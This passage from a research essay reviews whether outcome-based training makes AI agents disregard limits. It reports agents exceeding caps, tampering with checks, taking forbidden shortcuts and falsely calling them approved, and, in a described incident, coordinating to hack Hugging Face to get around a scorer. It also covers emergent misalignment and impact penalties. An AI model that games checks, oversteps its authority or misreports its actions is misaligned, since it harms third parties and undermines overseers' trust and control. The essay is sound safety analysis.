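Training on task reward made the model better at its job and much more likely to exceed the cap. Before training, fewer than half of the violations earned more than a permitted run could, which suggests that many were mistakes. After training, nearly all did. A developer who measured only the quality of the work would have seen steady improvement.

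In a second kind of task, the agent had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked. The model learned to alter the checks or reuse out-of-date reports. Violations that earned reward rose from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48, while real repair work, even under looser rules, fell from 0.93 to 0.21. This is ordinary reward hacking, which a better measure of the repair would have exposed, whereas a better measure of completed jobs would not have exposed the problem in the first task.

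Training also produced violations in nine of the request-limited cases where Shen had seen none before. The original model kept to the cap in all 36 attempts, but the trained model broke it in 32 of 36. Shen chose these cases because the original model had no violations in them, so its true violation rate there may have been low rather than zero.

### How rare the conflicts can be

Real training data presumably contains far fewer conflicts of this kind, so Shen also mixed them with ordinary tasks. After equal amounts of training, a model trained with conflicts in 25% of its tasks committed profitable violations in 19% of attempts at the request-limited jobs, compared with 81% for a model trained only on conflicts. But with more training, the first model's rate rose to 97.9% (47 of 48 attempts) after 128 updates. By then it had trained on 256 different tasks, about 64 of them conflicts, with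 eight attempts at each.

This is much faster than the policy-gradient account predicts for a rare habit with a small advantage, which would need thousands of updates. The result is still consistent with that account, because this model already committed profitable violations in one attempt in eight before training, and every conflict task offered it a sizeable gain.

The 25% figure probably overstates the danger from rare conflicts, though. The ordinary tasks were the same sort of work with a higher cap, so they also rewarded the model for making many requests and gave it no reason to check the cap. In a more varied mixture, most tasks would have nothing to do with requests, and the habit might spread more slowly or not at all.

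### How far the carelessness spreads

A model that had learned to disregard limits in general should also break new ones. Shen's model did so in some cases. When each account had its own cap, a rule absent from training, the model committed profitable violations in 75 of 96 attempts, compared with 15 for the original model. But when the instructions allowed no requests at all, it committed such violations in only 12 of 96 attempts, compared with 68 of 96 under the usual cap. It seems to have learned to exceed a cap more than to ignore a ban.

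Shen then tried the models on an unfamiliar workflow in which the agent had to finish and publish a piece of work. Partway through, the owner changed the validation rule and withdrew an earlier approval, so the agent needed a new report and a new approval before publishing. All the models did the work itself perfectly. The original model also followed the rules in 67.2% of attempts, the model trained on task reward in 53.1%, and the model trained with the penalty in 89.1%. Training on task reward alone lowered compliance by 14 points and training with the penalty raised it by 22, so most of the 36-point gap between the two trained models comes from the improvement with the penalty. In a harder version that combined these rules with changing permissions, training on task reward did not lower compliance, which was 42% for the original model and 45% after training.

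So the damage was severe on tasks like those in training and mild or absent on less similar ones. That fits a learned habit better than a general indifference to whatever the reward leaves out. The evidence is limited, however, because Shen trained only one model for each condition in these comparisons, and another run might have generalised differently.

The penalty worked well partly because Shen's program caught every violation, so the penalty only had to be larger than the gain from breaking a limit. When the model had a higher allowance, it used it in 94% of attempts, so the penalty hadn't simply made it overcautious. The penalty did much less for a model that had already learned to break the cap. After further training with the penalty, that model still exceeded the cap in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 after the same training without it.

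### Side effects in small grids

Shen's limits were all stated in the instructions. A robot that might break a vase in its path is a harder case, because nobody mentions the vase. The standard test of this is a small puzzle from DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each puzzle in the set has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score that also counts safety. In the side-effects puzzle, modelled on the game Sokoban, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A box stands in the way. The agent can push it down into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it, or take a longer route that pushes it sideways. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the corner route earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while the longer route gets 43 on both. An agent that maximises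 its reward therefore takes the corner route, which earns 2 more points of reward but carries a 10-point penalty in the hidden score.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these puzzles into text and gave them to four language models that had not been trained on them. They concluded that reward and hidden score did not differ much on the side-effects puzzle, unlike on the others.

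| Model | Reward | Hidden score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

These differences are small compared with the scores but large compared with the maximum possible difference, which is 10, for a box stuck in a corner. (A box stuck against a wall gives a difference of 5.) GPT-5-mini's average of 6.4 means that it left the box stuck in at least 64% of episodes, and by the same reasoning Qwen3-235B-Thinking did so in at least 95%.

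This doesn't show that the models disregarded anything. The prompt contained only the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves. It didn't mention the goal, the reward or the box, so a model had little reason to think anyone would want the box back. Good scores can be equally misleading. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect safety score because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect.

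Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but on four other puzzles, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to trap the box. In the most similar training puzzle, the short path crosses a tile where the model loses points only if a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The hidden score deducts the points whether or not the supervisor is there.

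Before training, the 7B and 14B models scored −50 or worse on both the reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, the successful 7B runs had a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the 14B model had about 40 and 25. Training produced a gap of about 15 points between the two measures, but it also raised the hidden score substantially, because the models had learned to reach the goal. As in Shen's request-limited tasks, violations increased as the models became more competent.

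The 7B model probably crossed the tile every time, while the 14B model probably went around it when the supervisor was present and crossed it otherwise, like the conditional email agent in Baum and colleagues' argument. If the supervisor is absent half the time, a gap of 15 implies a penalty of about 30. A model that always crosses the tile would incur this penalty in half the episodes and lose 15 points of average reward, which is how far the 7B model fell behind the 14B model. This inference relies on rounded averages, and the 14B model had not finished training.

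### When cheating changes a model's character

Outcome training might also make a model less considerate in areas that the reward never touched. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, which the models could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Some models learned of the tricks from hints in the prompt, and others from invented documents that the researchers had added to the models' earlier training. Models that took up cheating then misbehaved on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims.

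Outsiders couldn't examine Anthropic's models or tasks, so two groups repeated the experiment with open ones. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute used four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. For comparison, they gave the models the same training with the ways to cheat disabled. The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. It was worst in a test where the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a breach of the rules by a human colleague to get its own role expanded. Two copies of Olmo 3 7B that had learned to cheat framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials. On the other tests, they misbehaved in 10% of trials or fewer. In one version of the experiment, the largest model misbehaved less after training than before.

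Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that it could pass only by cheating, and ran each condition four or five times. Misalignment rose when a model began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat or where the researchers had closed the loopholes.

They then added a statement to the training prompt saying that cheating counted as good behaviour in this case. The models cheated just as much but scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts in their own models, so the remedy may not work everywhere.

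Where the remedy works, the reward alone doesn't explain the wider misbehaviour. Both sets of models earned the same reward for the same tricks, and differed only in what they had read about cheating in their prompts. The classical argument doesn't explain why a prompt would have this effect, and nobody rewarded the models for framing colleagues. A more likely explanation is that a model that learns to do something it regards as wrong takes on more of the character of someone who does wrong.

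Jose and Stastny tried to change that association beforehand by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as helpful to developers. The model came to speak well of cheating, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, while the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

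All of this concerns training that rewards cheating. An agent whose reward is accurate but incomplete, like the one that made too many requests, might never see itself as doing wrong, in which case training would not make it more careless in general in this way. Nobody seems to have tested whether rewarding harmful side effects changes a model's character in the same way.

### Instrumental goals during ordinary training

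The other half of the classical argument is that training for results will make agents more inclined to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue such instrumental goals. Its test, InstrumentalEval, consists of 76 written scenarios about behaviours such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour in question.

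In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the test to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training.

| Stage of training | Share of answers showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After training on examples | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% |
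| Step 175 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 450 | 35.5% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise in instrumental answers early in reinforcement learning followed by a fall, but most of the rise came during preference training, before any program had checked an answer. For the next 450 steps the rate mostly stayed between 34% and 41%, and the peak at step 200 is a single reading with a confidence interval from 34% to 58%. The fall is better established, because the final model gave significantly fewer instrumental answers than the model trained only on examples, and the rate also fell in a version with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

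This is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on outcomes makes a model more inclined to seek power. vigji also found no rise in reward-seeking in the same family of models. The result is not much evidence about agents, because extra resources and avoiding shutdown don't help a model answer a mathematics problem correctly, so the classical argument gives little reason to expect training on such problems to encourage power-seeking. The test also measures what a model writes about a scenario, and a model may have learned not to write about seeking power.

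The measurements have problems too. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200, though it agreed on 88% of answers from the final model. The researchers also cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length before answering. If later versions reasoned for longer, some of their apparently harmless answers may just be unfinished.

### What small models can show

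Most of these experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, and larger models might behave better or worse. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half the users wanted encouragement for something harmful, or agreement with their political views, and rated answers accordingly. The reward was the user's satisfaction, so it omitted the user's long-term interests. In one example, a young woman was thinking of smoking to stay thin, and a trained model told her to go for it, but it gave a more cautious user sensible advice about stress.

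The researchers measured how much more harmful each model was to users who rewarded harm than to other users. When the models played a therapist, this gap was smaller for larger models (a rank correlation of −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). When they were general assistants giving advice or discussing politics, the gap was bigger for larger models (0.81 and 0.72). In further tests, the researchers traced the reversal to details such as the role and the clues about each user. The therapist's prompt stated the user's weaknesses, but the assistant had to infer them from the way the user wrote, which larger models may do better.

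Larger models playing the therapist also found ways to please these users without encouraging the harm, for instance by using a warmer tone. Even when a reward favours harm over the agent's current behaviour, a harmless behaviour may earn as much, and a capable model may find it first. Shen's tasks rule this out by design, because every permitted run earns less than the best violation.

Experiments with built-in conflicts of that kind can show that a fairly careful language model will learn to break explicit limits when doing so earns more reward, even if nobody urges it to, but not how often such conflicts arise in ordinary training, because the researcher chose their frequency. Shen suspects that large training sets inevitably contain some, which is plausible, but nobody has published a count. Small models also tend to start out less careful than the models companies release, and how careful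 a model is at the start strongly affects what training reinforces.

The closest thing to a test on realistic training is the OpenAI experiment in which Jagadeesh and colleagues added conversations that rewarded good character to an ordinary training mixture. But they compared two ways of training, so the result doesn't show whether the ordinary mixture made the model worse than it was before training.

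A more decisive experiment would start with a capable model already trained to be considerate, and train copies of it on long tasks with a command line and accurate tests. In one group, deleting other people's files would sometimes make success more likely. In the other, the same files would be there but deleting them would bring no advantage. No instruction would mention the files. Each group would include several copies, and the researchers would vary the share of tasks in which deletion helped from perhaps 0.1% to 25%, then repeat the experiment with models of different sizes.

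Before and after training, they would test every copy on kinds of damage not seen in training, such as using up a shared budget or overloading a colleague's server. They would also ask each copy separately whether the owner would object, to distinguish ignorance from disregard. If the first group deleted more files but did no other new damage, training would have taught a narrow habit. If that group also began to do other damage whenever it was useful, and still predicted the objections correctly, the model would have learned to give other people's interests less weight. If neither group changed, that would be strong evidence for the hopeful view. An increase in damage by both groups would be the most worrying result, because it would mean that training on outcomes makes models less careful even when carelessness isn't rewarded.

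## Do today's agents knowingly cause harm in pursuit of a task?

An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. It did what the man had asked, so this was a side effect and not reward hacking, but it completed the task by harming the stranger. Unlike a robot that breaks a vase because it failed to predict that the vase would fall, the assistant could hardly have cancelled a reservation without predicting that somebody would lose it.

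An agent causes harm knowingly if it foresees the harm and expects the people affected to object. Better knowledge prevents harm that an agent doesn't foresee, but not harm that it foresees and disregards.

Outside researchers can't retrain the strongest commercial models to see whether an incentive makes them more harmful, so they have to rely on observing the models' behavior. They can check whether an agent had opened the document that forbids an action, and read what it wrote before acting. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, since a model may open the document but make little use of it, and its written reasoning may omit things that influenced it.

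### Forbidden shortcuts in office work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven command-line jobs of the kind a remote office assistant might do. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud service is about to slow down because the team has nearly used up its budget. The agent can scale the service back and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the shortcut is to use somebody else's privileged account or to disable the controls that will soon shut a machine down. Several shortcuts therefore involve the resources and continued operation that the classical argument expects agents to pursue. The prompts never suggested a shortcut, and a program checked what the agent had done.

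The researchers wrote eight versions of each job, and each model attempted every version three times. Models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 attempts (5.1%). That total includes two versions in which the shortcut was allowed, so the counts below separate those versions from the rest. These counts are calculated from the totals and differences that the researchers report.

| Version of the job | Shortcuts in 210 attempts |
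|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden, and the agent is monitored | 6 (2.9%) |
| Forbidden, and success is called critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden, critical, and described as existential | 3 (1.4%) |
| Policy is vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden, and the approved procedure cannot succeed | 37 (17.6%) |

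When the policy clearly forbade the shortcut and the approved procedure worked, models broke the rule in 17 of 840 attempts, or 2%. When the approved procedure could not succeed, they broke it about nine times as often. Calling the job critical made no difference. The models seem to have responded to what the shortcut would achieve rather than to verbal pressure, as the incentive inequality would suggest. But they did not take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 attempts where it was the only way to finish. An agent that cared only about the job would have taken it every time it noticed it.

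Some models took the shortcut far more often than others. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and these two account for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. However, each model made only 21 attempts in which the approved procedure could not succeed. A model that breaks the rule in 13% of such attempts would still have about a 5% chance of never breaking it in 21.

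Most of the agents that took the shortcut had information showing that it wasn't allowed. The researchers reviewed the records and confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to complete the task. In 69 of them, the agent had first opened the policy or another document that stated the limit, and in 74 it had first tried the approved procedure. GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after scaling back its services, so it took 500 from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and stopped. Some agents also described their actions falsely afterwards, for example by calling an unauthorised transfer approved. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat this as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no direct evidence of coherent, strategic planning against users.

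A small follow-up makes it harder to separate agents that don't know a rule from agents that don't care about it. The two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 new attempts at blocked versions of the three jobs with the most violations. They took it in 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy, and also in 4 of 18 when given an approved way to report that they were stuck. If these agents usually read the policy anyway, as those in the main experiment had, the reminder gave them little new information. It probably made the rule more prominent when they came to decide. A language model may therefore know about a limit and give it considerable weight at one moment but very little twenty steps later.

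The agents did short jobs in simulated workplaces, where no real colleagues could lose their credits. The researchers found clear signs that an agent suspected a test in only 11 of the 1,680 records, and ten of those 11 agents did not take the shortcut. A model could also suspect a test without writing it down.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, without any person telling them to, they broke into its production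 systems and took some private data and code.

About 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning. Most records were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models used in the attack, do much of the analysis. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so METR's counts are approximate and may make the agents look better than they were.

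The trouble began with tasks the agents couldn't do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many of the 198 were probably impossible, because ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the weakness the agent is supposed to use.

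### What the agents were trying to achieve

The agents broke into Hugging Face hoping to find information about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get around it. They had already found a general way to work out the flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. On an impossible task, no honest attempt could pass such a check. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected that the agents were trying to steal the answers, and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists this among the things she had got wrong.

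The scorer OpenAI used made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR took 100 agents from the hour when most agents joined and had its analysis agents label the reasons they gave for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
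| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason seemed to be the scorer for around 60 of them, and solutions or records of other attempts for roughly 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

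OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking over goals from one another. Although it describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver, its account partly agrees with METR's finding about the scorer. OpenAI also says that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. On either account, the agents were trying to pass without having done the task.

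The incident therefore combines reward hacking with a harmful side effect, two problems that are usually separate. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and in the process they damaged Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. A better scorer might have prevented the cheating, but the agents were already acting as if the scorer were stricter than it was, and this drove them to attack Hugging Face.

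A wish to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from a risky experiment. One reasoned that this sacrifice was rational because it had almost no chance of passing anyway. Others shared discoveries that could not help them. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and believes that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of that training. If so, the agents carried over a habit that had earned reward in training to a situation where it earned the individual agent none. This fits Turner's view, that reward strengthens habits, better than the idea that an agent calculates how to maximise its own score.

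### What the agents knew

Many agents recognised that they had no permission. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face. Another called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but noted that the goal was to find a solution. A third accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched samples of 10 to 30 records for what the agents understood and found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

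This is better evidence that the agents knowingly broke rules than the fact that an agent opened a policy file, because these agents stated the objection and then acted against it. They mostly recognised a limit on their authority. In the reasoning that METR and OpenAI have published, agents write much more about scope, permission and ethics than about the people at Hugging Face who would have to deal with the damage.

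Some objections did have an effect. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack clearly unethical and refused to take part. One agent that had the means to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines decided not to, though it carried on using stolen login details. When another agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a fellow agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. But overall, METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Between three and six agents in the whole collection considered alerting a person, and none tried.

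Some agents went ahead because they wrongly believed they had permission, not in open disregard of an objection. One agent stopped because the user had asked it to exploit the target, not an outside company. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, although its concern was valid and the other agent had no authority to settle it. Other models persuade themselves that what they are doing is acceptable. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An agent that has talked itself into falsely believing it has permission is hard to classify as either ignorant or knowing.

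### Four explanations

Much of this seems to fit the classical argument. The agents were stuck, so getting past the obstacle offered a large gain. Two thirds of the sample wanted infrastructure or login details, which are useful for almost any purpose, as instrumental convergence predicts. They treated another company's servers as something to use. A reader who commented on Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, and suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. That is close to the classical argument, though it may sound more reassuring. The argument is less able to explain why some agents sacrificed their own task and others refused to email a researcher or restart a machine. An agent that gave no weight to anything outside its task would have had little reason for such restraint. These agents seem to have given other people's interests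 some weight, but unevenly and usually too little.

Another explanation is that the tasks were broken. The trouble was very strongly linked to unsolved tasks, and repairing or removing them would probably have prevented most of it. But broken tasks don't explain why these agents so rarely gave up. An agent with an impossible task can say so and stop, as GPT-5.5 did when it was short of credits.

Training may partly explain this behavior. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a specific last-updated time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this sort of out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. This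 is the closest thing to direct evidence from a frontier model that ordinary outcome training can reinforce disregard for limits that nobody wrote into the reward. But it isn't a controlled experiment, and without a second run on repaired tasks, nobody can say how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from the model's growing ability to find such openings.

OpenAI also stresses that it had reduced the safeguards. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests so that it could measure the models' full ability, and the agents lacked the instructions that OpenAI's products give them. In a later test, the tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the production version's instructions and software, even though the network itself was unchanged. This suggests that these models do not have a fixed aim of passing by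 any means, and that reminding them of the limits can restore much of the weight they give those limits. The missing safeguards explain why nothing prevented the attack, but they do not explain why the agents attempted it. As far as METR could tell, the research model had been neither built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour nor trained only to be helpful.

The agents also influenced each other. On the morning of 11 July, about a fifth of the active agents were working on Hugging Face. Within hours of one agent showing a way in, more than nine tenths were. The 700 participants therefore did not decide independently, and for estimating how often a model would do this, the incident is closer to a single case. The share of agents that joined doesn't measure restraint either. It was a few percent at most, because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, but most of the others never found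 the messages and so never faced the choice. Influence explains the scale of the attack better than its origin, since in May, before the July tests began, a single agent in training had already used somebody's exposed login details for Hugging Face to look for a missing file.

These explanations mostly answer different questions, and they can all be partly true. Most likely, training had made the model unusually persistent and willing to go around obstacles, impossible tasks gave it obstacles it could not legitimately get past, and the agents' messages spread the resulting behavior in a setting with few safeguards. The claim about training matters most to the dispute over reinforcement learning, but it has been tested the least.

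Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion, writing that the incident feels more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, because so many agents cooperated for so long on aims nobody had given them. That is a judgement about where the trend is going. The agents in July were trying to fool a scorer, and Cotra says they were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game.

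### Measurements from other models

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a big improvement on the failure OpenAI had just seen. But OpenAI was by then also expanding the training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of overreach that nobody had yet noticed.

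A broader measurement shows a smaller change. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI lists the models' awareness of being tested as a limitation. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical essay, points out that less serious flags were almost exactly as common as before, and argues that this is difficult to explain unless OpenAI had suppressed particular failures without fixing the underlying problem. But a real, moderate increase in concern for others could also remove serious misbehaviour first. Suppose an agent weighs a gain of 0.1 against $w$ times the hours of work somebody else will lose. Raising $w$ from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the largest harm it will accept from 5 hours to 2.5, so it stops causing harms between those two values but causes smaller ones as before.

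The same essay reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Astra took malicious actions in simulated environments up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether internet access was within the task's scope. Similarly, a vague policy more than tripled the use of shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. Breaking an unclear limit is weaker evidence that an agent knew it was doing wrong. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and an agent that believes this may expect to hurt nobody. According to the publication Transformer, the institute added that in earlier incidents, just before going out of bounds, models from other companies had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated. Such a belief can be an honest mistake or an excuse, but acting on it does the same damage in either case.

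The most direct claim about what agents know comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that analysis of the network's internal activity indicates the model is aware, as it acts, that these actions are transgressive. This evidence depends on how well researchers can interpret internal activity rather than on what the model writes. The model could also recognise an act as a transgression without predicting who will suffer from it. But if the finding is right, better knowledge alone would not have stopped Mythos 5 in those cases.

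Risk can rise even when misbehavior is rare, because more capable models can do more damage. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* discusses why Anthropic described an earlier Mythos model both as its best aligned by every measure and as the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. The model rarely acted recklessly, but it was extremely capable when it did. If a new model misbehaves half as often and does ten times the damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests as the reason.

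Reports from users cover ordinary work, but they are much weaker evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints, mainly from programmers' forums and social sites. A language model classified 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job. The 622 complaints about destructive actions could come from 622,000 tasks, at a rate of one in a thousand, or from 622 million, at a rate of one in a million. The collection therefore can't show how often agents cause harm or whether they know they are doing so. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective, with 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, but a list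 of known cases can't provide a rate either.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the July test with the same model. METR could not query it, and OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model. But researchers could build a sealed copy of the situation, with an invented company in place of Hugging Face, and run other strong models in it while changing one condition at a time.

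| Change to the test | If attacks mostly stop, the main cause was probably |
|---|---|
| Replace impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones | Broken tasks |
| Restore the production instructions | Missing safeguards |
| Prevent agents from communicating | Influence among agents |
| Make it clear that the company's systems hold nothing useful | Pursuit of the task |

More than one change might work, and then the size of each effect would matter, as would the effect of combining them. If agents still attacked whenever the company's systems were useful, even when working alone on solvable tasks with clear instructions, that would be strong evidence for the classical reading.

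None of these changes measures how much weight an agent gives to the people it harms. To measure that, researchers could keep the gain fixed and vary the harm, from a few minutes of somebody's time to the loss of a hospital's records. An agent that ignores other people's interests would attack equally often in every case, while one that gives them some weight would stop at some level of harm, which would show roughly how much weight it gives them. To check that the model understands the harm, the researchers would also need to ask separate copies of it what the attack would do and who would object. They would have to vary whether the agents had reason to think the company was real, because an agent that attacks only what it believes is a simulation may never knowingly harm anyone. They should not rely on written reasoning alone. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*,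 a review of OpenAI's safety report, notes that Astra can avoid incriminating itself in what it writes before acting.

Only developers can test the role of training. OpenAI knows roughly how often its model probed forbidden systems at different points in one training run. It could repeat part of such a run from the same starting point, training one copy on the original tasks and another on a version without the impossible tasks or any reward for going out of bounds. If probing rose only in the first copy, the reward would be the cause. If it rose in both, repairing tasks would not be enough, and the habit would have to come from something more general, such as training models never to give up.

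## Can the omitted values be put back into training?

Developers can train an agent to avoid a particular harm once somebody has named it and a program can detect it, as Shen did with the penalty for breaking a stated limit. Protecting things that nobody thought to name is harder. Researchers who accept the classical argument have mostly looked for a general substitute for the missing list of values, such as a penalty on change itself. The hopeful view is that a language model has already learned roughly what the list contains. The argument about outcome training is a reason to doubt any penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh.

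### Choosing what to compare the world with

An impact penalty reduces the reward according to how much the agent has changed the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide the design into two choices: a baseline state $s'$ to compare the world with, and a measure $d$ of how far the actual state differs from it. At each step the agent receives

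$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily impact counts against the task. A flat ban on irreversible changes would be simpler, but it would stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. With a penalty, the robot still makes the omelette if the reward for it exceeds the charge for the eggs, and it still walks around a vase when breaking it would save only a couple of steps.

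Measuring side effects against the agent's starting state, the obvious baseline, fails when the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt first.

A better baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for saving a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. If it had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. At 0.05 per step, with 30 steps left, the penalty totals 1.5. The agent does best by lifting the vase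 off the belt, collecting the reward and putting the vase back, which researchers call offsetting.

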